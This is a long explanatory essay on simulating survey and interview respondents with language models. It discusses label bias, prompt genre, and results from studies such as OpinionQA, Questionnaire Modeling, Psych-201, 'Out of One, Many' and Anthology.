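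A third method, which *From Retrieval to Weights* describes as standard for models that don't follow instructions, scores the words of each option. The researcher adds up the log-probabilities of the tokens in an option such as "neither good nor bad" and divides by the number of tokens, so that longer options aren't penalized. This avoids label bias, but a model may spread its probability over many phrases with the same meaning, such as "a good thing" and "good riddance". *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) finds that listing the options in the prompt puts much more probability on them. However, adding such a list to the end of a forum post makes the prompt much less like a forum post.

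Classification errors can distort comparisons between genres. Forum users are often sarcastic, while surveys seldom give respondents the opportunity to be. A classifier that misclassifies sarcastic text could therefore produce a difference between the two documents even if the underlying opinions were identical.

### The quiet afternoon again

Several of these problems appear in the example from QSTN's guide. A tiny base model wrote about percentages until the cue "Answer: (" led it to choose A, reading a book. The guide also gives probabilities of 0.658 for reading, 0.227 for a walk, 0.054 for cooking and 0.061 for music.

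In the code as printed, 0.658 and the other letter probabilities come from a fresh copy of the plain survey rather than from a prompt ending in "Answer: (", and the default template in QSTN's documentation adds no answer cue. The software limited the output to the four letters and renormalized their probabilities. So the model apparently favored reading at a point where, given an almost identical prompt, it had gone on to write about percentages. The guide doesn't give the four letters' total probability before renormalization, which would show how seriously to take this result.

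The preference for A could still reflect the genre. The implied author may be someone who fills in surveys about hobbies and likes books, or the page may be a report of results that lists the most popular activity first. The preference could also come from label bias.

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues suspected that models favour the label A because so many English sentences start with the word "A". They tested this by relabelling option B as I, which starts even more sentences, and small models then favoured I. If they are right, part of the label bias comes from the model treating the document as ordinary prose in which a new sentence is due next, which is not the genre the researcher intended.

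Running all 24 orders of the four activities, with and without the cue, would help separate these explanations. The model would be responding to the activity if reading scored about 0.658 wherever it appeared, and to the label if A scored about 0.658 whatever it stood for. Any difference between the two prompts that remained after averaging over the orders would be better evidence that the document has an effect.

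### Forty-three models fill in a census form

In the most thorough study of label bias in surveys, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues put 25 questions from the US Census Bureau's 2019 American Community Survey to 43 models with between 110 million and 175 billion parameters. The base models included GPT-2, GPT-3, Pythia, Llama 2 and Llama 3, and the post-trained ones included GPT-4. The questions covered topics such as sex, health insurance, education and income. The researchers compared the models' answers with about 3.2 million real responses to the survey.

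The researchers' main measure was normalized entropy, which is 1 when answers are spread evenly across the options and 0 when they all fall on one. The entropy of people's answers varies a lot between questions. People divide almost equally on sex, while nearly all say no when asked whether they gave birth in the past year. With the options in their original order, each base model had a similar entropy on every question, and larger models had higher entropies. All the models were substantially biased toward answering A, and those with up to a few billion parameters gave mostly A's. When the researchers also shuffled the letters, so that A no longer had to come first, the label affected the models' answers more than the position did.

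They then averaged over the orders in which the answer choices were listed. The base models' entropy was about 1 for every question, the value for an even split, whatever the model's size. The apparent differences between the models were mostly differences in label bias. Post-trained models varied more from question to question, but their answers were still closer to an even split than to those of the American population. GPT-4 came closest to the census, but its answers were nearer to the census than to an even split on only 6 of the 25 questions.

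A sceptic might blame the exam-like prompt. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues therefore tried eight other styles on the models with public weights.

| Kind of change | Prompt styles |
|---|---|
| Census context | A line saying that the question is from the American Community Survey; an instruction to answer a question from that survey; an instruction to answer as if living in a US household |
| Second person | "What is your sex?" in place of "What is this person's sex?" |
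| Instructions | A request to read carefully and select one option; the same request with an example of the format |
| Chat | A human asks, and an assistant's reply begins by saying what it would pick if it had to |
| Interview | An interviewer asks, and the answer follows "Me:" |

The conclusions stayed the same. The chat and interview styles are real changes of genre, so this is evidence that the pattern doesn't depend on one layout. But all eight styles kept the list of lettered options, which may be why the same problem with letters appeared in all of them.

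The researchers also had models fill in whole questionnaires, with each model's earlier answers in the prompt. They then trained a classifier to tell the simulated people from an equal number of real ones, so guessing would be right half the time. The classifier was right more than 90 percent of the time on the census data and at least 99 percent of the time on a 2016 election survey in the interview style.

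### Why an even split looks like a point of view

Suppose a model answers a yes-or-no question 50–50, while one group of people divides 52–48 and another 80–20. The model is 2 points from the first group and 30 from the second, so it appears to represent the first. It would also be 30 points from a group that divided 20–80, although that group holds the opposite opinion to the second. Over many questions, a model that keeps answering 50–50 will seem closest to whichever group is most evenly split, and the ranking of groups will contain no information about the model's own leanings.

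Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found this pattern in the census and in the opinion surveys that earlier researchers had used. Santurkar and colleagues had reported that base models agreed best with lower-income people, moderates, Protestants and Catholics, and poorly with widowed people and those over 65. On those surveys, the groups the models agreed with best had the most evenly split answers within their income, ideology or religion category, while widowed people and those over 65 had the least evenly split answers within marital status and age. The reported agreement may therefore reflect how evenly each group's answers were split more than it reflects the training text.

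The overall pattern is robust across the eight styles, but genre could still have a large effect on a base model's answers to a particular opinion question. Entropy doesn't show which answer a model favors. If 40 percent of a model's answers were "yes" in a survey record and 60 percent in an interview, its entropy would be 0.97 in both and would not reflect the 20-point change. Changes in opposite directions on different questions could also cancel out in an average.

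The models are also old, and nobody seems to have repeated the census test on base models from 2025 or 2026. The closest evidence comes from Bhatt and Ivanova, who tested base and post-trained versions of Llama 3.1, Gemma 3 and Falcon 3 on questions with right answers and still found label bias. On one set of yes-or-no questions about short stories, the 8-billion-parameter base version of Llama 3.1 gave the same answer about 91 percent of the time, when the correct share was 50 percent. The post-trained version gave it 63 percent of the time. The base model did much better on four-option exam questions, where its answers were between 4 and 15 points from an even spread of letters.

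*Post-training makes large language models less human-like* reports more encouraging results for newer base models. It measures the probability a model assigns to each choice a real participant made, given a transcript that includes the instructions and all of that person's earlier choices. Qwen base models improved with each generation, which they could not have done by always spreading probability evenly over the valid choices. But these were psychology experiments, not opinion polls, and a long transcript gives the model far more information than a single survey question does.

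### Changing the form of the question

Survey researchers have documented many biases in human respondents too. Tjuatja and colleagues tested nine models for five of these biases, using pairs of questions adapted from Pew surveys. They kept the layout the same throughout, so the study concerns wording and response options more than genre.

People tend to agree with whatever a question suggests. When the wording invited agreement, the 70-billion-parameter base version of Llama 2 moved 7 points towards agreement, while the 13-billion-parameter base version moved 12 points away from it. The chat versions of the two smaller models showed no significant change. Adding or removing a middle option affected the chat models more, shifting their answers by 20 to 26 points, compared with at most 12 in the base models.

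The biggest effect came from switching a question's wording between "allowed" and "forbidden". The three base models moved between 42 and 60 points in the opposite direction from people. Label bias could explain this on its own. The measure subtracts the share answering A to one wording from the share answering B to the other, since those answers mean the same thing. A model that picked A 80 percent of the time whatever the question would score 20 − 80 = −60, almost exactly the smallest base model's result. That was also the model for which fewer than one token in a hundred was a valid answer.

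Typing errors, which hardly affect people's answers, affected the chat models more than the base models. Where both versions of a model changed significantly, the chat version usually changed more, by 68 percent on average. The large base model was the most human-like of the nine models, but typing errors still changed its answers on some sets of questions.

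## Survey records and exams

Most of the survey prompts described so far consist of a question, lettered options and the cue "Answer:". This layout fits an exam as well as a completed questionnaire. Without the cue, the same lines could come from a pollster's published report.

### An answer key, a respondent or a percentage

In an exam printed with its solutions, the letter after "Answer:" comes from an answer key. One option is correct, and every copy has the same letter there. In a survey record, the letter comes from one respondent, and the next record in the file may have a different letter. In a polling report, the pollster has added up the answers, so a percentage usually follows each option.

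Polling reports are full of such figures. Pew Research Center (2025) wrote that in February 2025, 31 percent of American adults thought religion was gaining influence, and that the share who thought it was losing influence had fallen from 80 to 68 percent in a year. Pew's *Beyond Red vs. Blue* (2021), a report on the survey that included the religion item, has "% who say" above many of its charts. A base model that has learned this pattern should predict a number after "very good for society". When the tiny model in QSTN's guide drifted into a remark about percentages, it was probably continuing the text as a polling report.

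The same probability means something different in each type of document. Suppose a model gives the letter for "neither good nor bad" a probability of 0.35. In a survey record, this predicts that 35 percent of respondents would choose that option, which matches Pew's result. In an exam, it means the model assigns a 35 percent chance to that letter being the one in the answer key. An even split across the options would predict a divided public in a survey record, but in an exam it would give no indication of which answer is correct. In a report, the model writes the forecast as a number, such as "35%". That number is either a prediction of public opinion or Pew's figure reproduced from the training data, and its probability measures only the model's confidence in it.

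Asking the question twice in one document might show whether a model treats the document as an exam or as a file of survey records. If the first copy of the religion item is answered "A" and the document is an exam, the second copy should have the same answer. If the document is a survey file and the second copy belongs to a new respondent, the second answer should be almost as uncertain as the first was. Language models also tend to repeat text just because it has recently appeared, so a researcher would need to compare the result with results from documents that are clearly exams and documents that are clearly survey files.

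### Words that tip the balance

Adding a few words should favor one reading over the others. The additions below are invented, except for "Refused" and "% who say", which come from Pew. The last two columns are predictions based on how such documents usually look, not measured effects.

| Added to the religion item | Likely document | Expected next text |
|---|---|---|
| "Choose the best answer (1 point)" above the question | Exam | The letter in the key |
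| Two solved questions about the causes of the Reformation | Exam | The letter in the key |
| "Respondent 4417" and an answered question about church attendance | Survey record | That person's letter |
| "Refused" as the last option | Survey record | One person's letter, very occasionally the last |
| "% who say" above the options, and no answer cue | Published report | A number |

Pew's own wording also points to a survey rather than an exam, because it begins "Do you think", and an answer key can't specify what a particular reader thinks. Other additions are less decisive. For example, an instruction to read carefully and select one option could appear at the top of either an exam or a questionnaire.

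### How opinion polls came to look like exams

The lettered multiple-choice layout became standard through tests of knowledge. The best known is MMLU, a large set of questions on academic and professional subjects that Dan Hendrycks and colleagues published in 2020. A lettered test is easy to score, since a researcher only has to check whether the correct letter has the highest probability, and it also works on base models.

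Santurkar and colleagues cite that work as a source for their prompts. Their dataset, OpinionQA, draws on 15 Pew polls from 2017 to 2021 and includes the answers of 60 demographic groups. By default, the model sees a single survey question in the exam layout, with nothing before it. The researchers kept Pew's wording almost unchanged, along with the order of the options and the final "Refused".

The "Refused" option gives a rough check on how well base models predicted real survey records. Pew's respondents refused about 1.5 percent of the time. The base models put between 13 and 21 percent of their answer probability on refusing, while OpenAI's three larger post-trained models put between 2 and 4 percent. On the religion item, which has six options including "Refused", a model that split its probability evenly, regardless of what the options meant, would put 17 percent on refusing. The base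 models were closer to an even split than to the rate at which people refuse.

### What an examiner might do to a value question

If a base model treats the prompt as an exam, it predicts the answer that an examiner would put in the key. Examiners have to defend their keys, so they might favor the textbook answer, the official position, or the view that nearly everyone shares. A model that has learned this would shift towards such answers on questions about values, even if the people in its training text disagree widely. A researcher could test this hypothesis directly by giving base models the same value questions under exam headings and survey headings, and averaging the results over different orders of the options.

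The hypothesis makes a clear prediction for some questions and hardly any for others. The answer key for a question about torture would probably follow international law. For a question about the decline of organized religion, a sociology exam might treat "neither good nor bad" as the correct, detached answer, while an exam at a religious school might use "very bad". Without more context, the model could predict that the question has a correct answer but spread its probability across several options.

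In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei (2026) had base models mark moral claims as true or false (for example, that it is polite to quit a job with no notice) and used crowdworkers' judgments as the answer key. The study is related to exams, but it did not test the exam format. When asked directly, the 8-billion-parameter base version of Llama 3.1 did only slightly better than chance on a collection of everyday moral judgments.

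They then used a search procedure that needs no human labels. It marks a few claims at random, then adds or changes marks to make each one more probable given all the others, while ruling out contradictions. The final marks agreed with the crowd's at least 81 percent of the time for all four models tested. The small Llama model rose from 65 to 86 percent on a separate set of commonsense moral questions, but only from 52 to 60 percent on questions about which of two experiences is more pleasant.

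The procedure in effect builds a long sheet of solved exercises, and the most predictable completion of that sheet was close to the consensus. That fits the examiner hypothesis, but the solved claims may simply have made the task clearer. The direct prompt was also designed to make a base model behave like an assistant, so the two conditions differed in several ways. The second dataset excludes ambiguous questions, so it contains few cases like the religion item, where the public is divided.

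In another test, Alizadeh and colleagues asked models whether various groups have the rights listed in the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, and counted "false" as an error. This answer key can mark a defensible reply wrong, since a survey respondent who says that poor people don't have some right may be complaining about the world as it is. All the models made fewer errors when the claim was that people should have the right.

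### Reading OpinionQA's scores

OpinionQA's agreement score depends on how far probability would have to move along the answer scale to turn the model's distribution into the human one. For each question it is

1 − W / (N − 1),

where N is the number of options, leaving out "Refused", and W is the distance moved, with neighboring options one step apart. The overall score is the average across questions, and 1 is a perfect match.

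On the religion item, a model that split its probability equally among the five options would score 0.92 against Pew's respondents. A model that put all its probability on "neither good nor bad", the most common human answer, would score 0.77. A confident model can therefore score much lower than one that spreads its probability out, even when it picks the most popular answer. This affects any comparison of base and post-trained models, because the post-trained text-davinci-003 typically put more than 99 percent of its probability on one option.

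Santurkar and colleagues report these scores for two base models and for post-trained models from the same families. They warn that AI21 Labs published few details about its models, so j1-grande may have had some instruction tuning too.

| Group | j1-grande (base) | j1-grande-v2-beta (post-trained) | davinci (base) | text-davinci-003 (post-trained) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income under $30,000 | 0.825 | 0.813 | 0.801 | 0.692 |
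| Income $100,000 or more | 0.794 | 0.790 | 0.777 | 0.708 |
| Less than high school | 0.827 | 0.812 | 0.801 | 0.684 |
| Postgraduate | 0.788 | 0.789 | 0.775 | 0.716 |
| Republican | 0.797 | 0.776 | 0.769 | 0.679 |
| Democrat | 0.792 | 0.795 | 0.781 | 0.718 |

OpenAI's post-trained model agreed more with richer and better-educated people, the reverse of the pattern in davinci. AI21's post-trained model kept the base model's pattern. Post-training evidently doesn't change every model's opinions in the same way, at least as measured with this prompt.

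The differences between parties are less reliable than the table suggests. When the researchers shuffled the answer options, a change that has nothing to do with politics, davinci's 0.012 tilt towards Democrats became a 0.003 tilt towards Republicans. Two post-trained models had also shown an apparent tilt towards Democrats. After the shuffle, AI21's model tilted towards Republicans instead, while the tilt of OpenAI's text-davinci-003 grew from 0.039 to 0.047. That tilt is an average over many topics, and on religion text-davinci-003 agreed best with conservatives.

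Santurkar and colleagues also checked whether adding instructions to the prompt changed the results. One version told the model to read the question carefully and select one option, and another also gave an example of the format. They conclude that the ranking of models and groups stayed broadly the same. The scores seem to have changed more. Davinci's overall agreement was 0.793 with the standard prompt, 0.844 with the instruction, and 0.852 with both the instruction and the example. A rise of 0.05 is larger than any gap between groups in davinci's column above. However, the comparison may not be fair, because the standard prompt's scores may come from a different set of questions. The check was supposed to cover 500 questions on which groups often disagree, but the standard prompt's scores by age are within 0.002 of those for the full dataset.

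The researchers also added personas. They presented each one in three ways, as an answered survey question, a short self-description, and an instruction to pretend. This changed the genre along with the persona.

For each question, the researchers kept whichever version came closest to the group's real answers, so the published scores can't show which document worked best. Choosing the best of several versions after seeing the human answers also raises the scores by itself. Most models improved modestly, but the gaps between groups remained. Davinci reached 0.873 when imitating people who earned under $30,000 and 0.841 when imitating those who earned $100,000 or more.

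### Sixty answers from one politician

A completed questionnaire gives much more information about a person than a party label does. *Leveraging In-Context Learning for Political Bias Testing of LLMs* (Haller, Vamvas and colleagues, 2025) uses such questionnaires in a method called Questionnaire Modeling. The data came from Smartvote, a service that helps voters compare candidates, and covered 192 of the 200 politicians who won seats in the 2023 Swiss elections. They had answered the questionnaire before the vote. The researchers gave a model one politician's yes-or-no answers to 60 policy questions, on topics such as the retirement age, wolves and nuclear power, and had it predict whether that politician agreed with one of seven broader statements. They repeated this for each politician and averaged the results.

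In the invented forum, one answer shifted the author mix, and several should narrow it very quickly. Suppose that half the politicians are on the left and half on the right, and that on each question 90 percent of the left and 20 percent of the right say yes. If answers are independent within each side, the probability that the respondent is on the left rises from 0.50 to 0.82 after one yes, 0.95 after two, and 0.99 after three. Sixty answers leave little doubt about a respondent's side, only about where that person disagrees with it. Averaging over real politicians then restores the variety that a single questionnaire removes.

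Questionnaire Modeling measures something different from OpinionQA's default, which is a bare question. A bare question shows which respondents a model treats as likely when the prompt gives almost no information about them. Questionnaire Modeling shows whether the model can predict a particular respondent's answers, and whether its errors lean in one direction on average.

The table gives the percentage of politicians whose answer each version of Llama 3.1 predicted correctly. The "majority" column gives the score for always predicting the more common answer.

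| Statement, in short | Majority | 8B base | 70B base | 70B post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The state should redistribute income and wealth | 52.3 | 77.3 | 82.0 | 88.4 |
| Protect the environment even if it limits growth | 52.0 | 81.4 | 77.4 | 88.7 |
| Digitalization offers more opportunities than risks | 88.9 | 74.9 | 88.3 | 88.9 |
| Everyone benefits from a free market in the long term | 62.0 | 39.7 | 60.9 | 95.5 |
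| The innocent have nothing to fear from state security | 54.6 | 30.8 | 26.5 | 71.9 |
| Punishing criminals matters more than reintegrating them | 51.1 | 22.4 | 24.1 | 83.9 |
| A child does best with one parent at home full-time | 70.1 | 15.2 | 22.0 | 70.1 |
| Average | 61.6 | 48.8 | 54.5 | 83.9 |

The post-trained 8-billion-parameter version averaged 64.1 percent, also well above its base version. Haller and colleagues call this advantage surprising, since a base model is trained only to continue documents. The third pair they tested, two versions of the 7-billion-parameter OLMo, did badly both with post-training (37.1 percent) and without it (35.1 percent). The base version answered no every time.

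Some of the Llama base models' scores are too low to result from guessing. On the question of punishing criminals, predicting the same answer for every politician would have been right at least 48.9 percent of the time, whichever answer it was, but the base models scored 22.4 and 24.1 percent. They must have picked up something about each respondent and applied it in reverse.

The base models may have predicted answers from how often each politician said yes, rather than from the politician's views. Many of the 60 questions ask whether the state should spend more, regulate more or extend a right, so politicians on the left probably said yes more often. A model that predicted yes for politicians who often say yes would do well on redistribution and the environment, where the left tends to agree, but badly on punishment and state security, where the right does. The base models' scores show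 roughly this pattern, but this explanation is only an inference from the table. Rewording half the policy questions so that the right would agree with them would test it.

Accuracy also doesn't reflect a base model's uncertainty, because a lean of 51 to 49 counts as a full prediction. The 70-billion-parameter base model's probability of yes averaged 55 percent, with a standard deviation of only 9 points, against 41 points for the post-trained version. The two versions' average probabilities of yes differed from the politicians' actual share by almost the same amount, 9.2 and 9.4 points. The smaller base model was off by 12.8 points, and its post-trained version by 28.7. This is a modest success, because a model can get the average right while being wrong about nearly every politician.

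Post-training reversed the direction of some errors. Both Llama base models overestimated agreement that a child does best with a parent at home, by 18 and 21 points, while their post-trained versions underestimated it by 29 and 27. A bare question would not have allowed this comparison, because "yes" and "no" were usually not among the base models' ten most likely next tokens.

The researchers also replaced the politicians' 60 answers with random ones. Across 50 rewordings of each statement, the 70-billion-parameter base model's error varied by about 4 points whether the answers were real or random. A completed questionnaire therefore makes a base model's answers more consistent even when it is filled in at random, presumably because it establishes the form of the document. The content still mattered, since random answers substantially shifted some of the errors and reversed the direction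 of this model's error on the environment. The last answer before the target question also had a strong influence, which fits poorly with the idea that the model's answer reflects the respondent's views as a whole.

The main reservation about the comparison is that the researchers formatted the survey as a chat rather than a plain survey record, even for the base models. They presented each question as a user's message and each answer as an assistant's reply, with the special markers that separate turns in a chat. Post-trained models have had much practice with these markers and base models may have had almost none, so some of the post-trained models' advantage could come from the format.

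### Records of what people did

*Post-training makes large language models less human-like* reaches the opposite result with a much larger collection of records. Its dataset, Psych-201, contains transcripts from psychology experiments with 208,021 participants and nearly 26 million responses. In one experiment, participants saw strings such as "seaplane" and "bunkpunk" and pressed one key for real English words and another for invented ones.

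Base models from the Qwen, Llama and Olmo families gave participants' actual responses a higher probability than their post-trained versions did in almost every comparison. The average gap, measured as Cohen's d (the average difference divided by the typical spread of the scores), was 0.11 for instruction tuning, 0.14 for training in step-by-step reasoning and 0.07 for training with images. By the usual convention even 0.2 is small, so the finding is more impressive for its consistency than its size. However, the gap from instruction tuning has grown from 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.16 in Qwen3.5.

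Overconfidence alone does not seem to explain this. A model that puts nearly all its probability on one response is penalized heavily when a person gives another, but post-trained models also did worse on simple accuracy, which has no such penalty. The harm seems to come from training a model to be an assistant rather than from further training in general, since Centaur, a model that researchers had further trained on earlier psychology transcripts, predicted responses in new tasks better than it had before that training (d = 0.28).

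The researchers ran the post-trained models with and without chat markers and found that these models did better without them. The main comparison therefore left the markers out, and the base models still did better. This is good evidence that the result doesn't depend on an awkward chat layout. The researchers describe the result as robust across prompt formats, but their check was narrow and doesn't show what would happen if the same choices appeared in a different genre, such as a participant's diary.

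The researchers made one addition that changes the genre slightly, a short interview before each transcript in which the participant gave details such as age, gender, nationality and education, and sometimes a clinical diagnosis. The interview barely affected the predictions, with effects ranging from slightly worse (d = −0.02) to slightly better (d = 0.02), and the results were similar for base and post-trained models.

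The long transcripts may be part of the reason. Psych-201 has about 125 responses per participant on average, and a person's earlier choices probably predict the next one better than age or nationality does. Transcript length wouldn't explain everything, because the preface was no more useful in experiments on development, where age does affect behavior. A stated party or religion could still matter a good deal in a single-question opinion poll.

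Most of the roughly one hundred studies new to Psych-201 measure behavior in tasks such as learning which option pays best, choosing between gambles or judging words. Only two are classified as moral judgment. Someone choosing between two slot machines has no party line to follow and no reason to worry about what others will think, so a model could predict such choices well and still misjudge people's views on religion.

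That difference in subject may be why the two studies disagree about post-training, but the chat markers are just as plausible a cause. Running the Swiss questionnaires again as plain text would help decide between these explanations. If the base models still got the statement about punishing criminals backwards, the markers would not be the cause.

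## Interview transcripts

A poll read aloud produces an interview transcript rather than a completed form. The transcript has two speakers, and a label at the start of each turn shows who is talking. The last label, such as "Respondent:", is the answer cue. The respondent's earlier turns are evidence about what they will say next, and even a few can reveal an age, a job or a grievance.

The labels also hint at why the conversation took place. "Interviewer:" and "Respondent:" suggest a research project, while a magazine usually prints the guest's name. "Q:" and "A:" appear in court depositions, magazine profiles and appliance advice pages. "Me:" suggests that one of the speakers wrote up the conversation afterwards, as people often do in humorous posts online.

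### Pollsters and journalists pick different people

Journalists interview people they think are worth reading about, often public figures, experts or activists, while pollsters try to interview a cross-section of the public. An article on the decline of organized religion might feature a bishop, the author of a book on atheism, or a sociologist who studies empty churches. If the transcript names a famous guest, the model has to predict that person's answer. If the guest is anonymous, the possible speakers remain varied but are still limited to the kinds of people journalists interview.

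The average answer may not show this difference. In the earlier invented example, ordinary respondents, supporters and opponents say yes to the religion item with probabilities of 0.55, 0.90 and 0.10. If a pollster's interviews have the same mix of people as the survey record, the probability of a yes is still 0.54. If a journalist's interviews contain 10 percent ordinary people and 45 percent of each camp, the probability is 0.505. The two scores are close, even though 90 percent of the journalist's interviewees are supporters or opponents.

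The pollster's and journalist's interviews differ on a second, similar question. After one yes, the probability of another is 0.60 in the pollster's interview and 0.79 in the journalist's, because the first answer has probably identified the journalist's guest as a supporter. Anyone using interview prompts should therefore ask several related questions in the same transcript and check how the answers correlate.

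### GPT-3 and the American election study

In *Out of One, Many*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2022) built artificial respondents from the answers of real Americans. They ran three studies with the largest version of GPT-3, a base model with 175 billion parameters. Only the third study used an interview; the first two used short first-person backstories, with sentences such as "Politically, I am a strong Republican."

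In the first study, GPT-3 continued each backstory with four words describing Democrats or Republicans. Human judges thought a person had written 61.2 percent of GPT-3's lists and 61.7 percent of the human lists. They guessed the writer's party correctly for 52.8 percent of GPT-3's lists and 60.1 percent of the human ones, compared with the third they would get right by guessing at random. So GPT-3's lists reflected the implied author, though less clearly than the human lists did.

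The second study took its backstories from the American National Election Studies, a long-running survey of voters. Each backstory ended with a phrase like "In 2016, I voted for", and the researchers compared the probabilities GPT-3 gave to the two main candidates' names. For 2016, the average probability for Donald Trump was 0.432, while his share among the real respondents was 0.477. The more probable candidate matched the respondent's actual vote in 87 percent of cases, with 97 percent for strong partisans and 62 percent for independents.

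For the third study, Argyle and colleagues turned the 2016 data into interview transcripts. The interviewer asked about topics such as race, churchgoing and party, and listed the options for nearly every question. The person's real answers followed the label "Me:", except for the last answer, which GPT-3 had to supply. The researchers did this for 4,270 people, putting each question last in turn.

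"Out of One, Many" tested whether GPT-3's answers were related to one another as people's are. It used Cramér's V, which runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when one answer gives more information about another. On average, V was only 0.026 lower for GPT-3 than for people, which the paper calls a "stunning correspondence". However, errors in opposite directions cancel in that average, and some of the strongest links were much weaker in GPT-3's answers. Between party and vote, V was 0.48 among people and 0.37 for GPT-3. Between ideology and churchgoing, it was 0.28 among people but only 0.07 when GPT-3 predicted churchgoing from the other answers. A model that barely connects politics with churchgoing would poorly predict who welcomes the decline of organized religion.

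Many of the raw percentages were also wrong.

| Answer | People (%) | GPT-3 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Attends religious services | 58.3 | 60.4 |
| Discusses politics | 86.4 | 89.6 |
| Voted in 2016 | 87.1 | 83.2 |
| Voted for Hillary Clinton (voters only) | 48.4 | 23.3 |
| Voted for Donald Trump (voters only) | 43.8 | 24.5 |
| Voted for "someone else" (voters only) | 7.8 | 52.3 |
| White | 80.3 | 97.4 |
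| Male | 48.1 | 75.9 |
| Has a graduate degree | 19.6 | 0.2 |

The second study, which used the backstories, counted only continuations naming the two main candidates, so it could not record votes for "someone else." If those votes are also left out of the interviews, Trump's share is 51 percent, compared with about 43 percent after the backstories and 48 percent among real voters in the same election. Genre is only one possible reason for the difference between the interviews and the backstories, since the backstories contained slightly different facts and the researchers sampled answers in one study and read off probabilities in the other.

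The order of the options may explain some of the errors. "Someone else" came last, so GPT-3 may have repeated the most recent option. But it also chose "male" and "White" too often, and those came first. The table covers only the 1,782 people for whom every human and GPT-3 answer was valid. Nearly a quarter of GPT-3's answers about voting were invalid, even though the interviewer had just listed the valid ones.

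### Anthology's life stories

These transcripts give little more than a dozen facts about each person. Moon and colleagues developed a method called Anthology that gives each person a life story. They generated about 10,000 stories by prompting davinci-002, an OpenAI base model, with "Tell me about yourself" and a few follow-up questions about age, upbringing and interests. In one story, the narrator moved from the Dominican Republic to New York at age three and likes to sit alone at the back of the cinema.

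Because the researchers had not told the model whom to write about, they had to infer the narrators' demographic traits. GPT-4o, a post-trained model, searched each story for the narrator's age, income and education. Llama 3 then answered demographic questions as the narrator, 40 times each, for any of these traits that GPT-4o could not find and for race, gender and party in every case. The researchers used the distribution of its answers to assign a probability to each trait.

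The researchers then matched stories to Pew's real respondents. They scored each pairing by multiplying the probabilities that the narrator has each of the respondent's traits. If a narrator has a 0.8 probability of being aged 30 to 49 and a 0.9 probability of being a woman, the score for a woman of that age is 0.72. "Greedy" matching gives each respondent the highest-scoring story and allows stories to be reused. "Maximum weight" matching uses each story at most once and maximizes the total score.

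Finally, they added the matched respondent's traits to the end of the story and asked Pew's questions in order, keeping the earlier questions and answers in the prompt. The document therefore changes from something like an oral history into a multiple-choice form. Because it also states the respondent's age, race and income, the results don't isolate the effect of the story.

The table shows how far each base model's answers were from the public's, so lower numbers are better. The biographies are lists of traits written as first-person sentences. Moon and colleagues generated the "made-to-order" stories by telling a post-trained version of Mixtral what kind of person to write about.

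| Model | Persona | Food and medicine | Politics | AI and human enhancement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | Biography | 0.254 | 0.348 | 0.296 |
| Llama-3-70B | Questions and answers | 0.238 | 0.371 | 0.327 |
| Llama-3-70B | Made-to-order story | 0.244 | 0.419 | 0.302 |
| Llama-3-70B | Matched story (greedy) | 0.227 | 0.313 | 0.288 |
| Mixtral-8x22B | Biography | 0.260 | 0.359 | 0.237 |
| Mixtral-8x22B | Questions and answers | 0.347 | 0.429 | 0.395 |
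| Mixtral-8x22B | Made-to-order story | 0.236 | 0.378 | 0.215 |
| Mixtral-8x22B | Matched story (greedy) | 0.247 | 0.392 | 0.320 |
| Two random halves of the public | | 0.057 | 0.091 | 0.081 |

The matched stories did best on all three surveys with Llama, but with Mixtral the plain biography beat them on two, including the politics survey that contains the religion item. The paper's claim that Anthology consistently outperforms the other methods is therefore too strong.

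Its abstract also reports improvements of "up to 18%" in matching people's answers and 27 percent in consistency. The only comparison in the body that gives these figures is between greedy matching and attaching respondents' traits to stories at random, for Llama on the food and medicine survey. Both methods use stories, so the figures measure the benefit of choosing a suitable story rather than of having one at all.

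The 18 percent comes from a fall in the average distance from 0.270 to 0.227. The 27 percent comes from a fall from 1.362 to 1.070 in the gap between the model's correlations and the public's, where each correlation is between answers to two different questions. Moon and colleagues calculated this gap by squaring the difference for each pair of questions, adding the squares and taking the square root. Both percentages use the smaller number as the base, and as reductions from the random result they would be 16 and 21 percent. Compared with the biography on the same survey, the matched stories reduced the two measures by 11 and 3 percent.

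All the published prompts label the turns "Question:" and "Answer:". The paper's experiments compare personas and ways of matching them, but not turn labels, so they don't show whether "Surveyor:" and "Respondent:" or "Interviewer:" and "Interviewee:" would have worked better.

### Longer interviews and partisan hostility

A single question limits how much a narrator reveals. In *Deep Binding of Language Model Virtual Personas*, Kang, Moon and colleagues (2025) had base models answer a series of questions from the American Voices Project, which collects oral histories. The questions covered topics such as the narrator's life, neighbourhood and political views. A post-trained model checked each answer, and the base model generated a new one if it failed. The interviews averaged about 2,500 tokens, compared with about 470 for an Anthology story.

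The researchers wanted to know whether a simulated Democrat answers as a Democrat would, or as outsiders imagine a Democrat would. So they chose surveys about how partisans see each other. In one, people rated both parties on traits such as morality and intelligence. Among real people, the hostility gap, which is the difference between how a party's own members and its opponents rate it, was 1.63 points for one party and 1.61 for the other.

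| Base model | Traits as questions and answers | Anthology story | Long interview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Small | 0.05 / 0.12 | 1.00 / 1.01 | 1.02 / 1.07 |
| Mixtral-8x22B | 0.69 / 0.59 | 0.71 / 0.60 | 1.26 / 1.32 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.23 / 0.23 | 0.38 / 0.82 | 0.76 / 1.02 |
| Qwen2-72B | 0.14 / 0.19 | 0.82 / 0.86 | 0.70 / 0.94 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.09 / 0.09 | 0.77 / 0.82 | 0.70 / 0.94 |

All the simulated partisans were milder than real partisans. Putting only a party label in the prompt produced very little hostility in most models. Long interviews got closer to the human gap than Anthology's stories did in eight of the ten comparisons. The post-trained GPT-4o, using a more elaborate method, came closer still, at 1.26 and 1.49, but its simulated partisans agreed with their own side far too much. Relative to the spread of answers, its gap for the first party was 3.63, compared with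 2.21 among people.

Another survey asked partisans to guess how the other side would rate each party. Real Democrats exaggerated by 1.09 points and real Republicans by 1.18. Mixtral with long interviews exaggerated by nearly the same amounts, 1.09 and 1.15. Qwen2-72B's figure for Republicans was far too high, at 2.72. Llama-3.1-70B got the direction wrong for both parties when given only a list of questions and answers, but got it right with long interviews.

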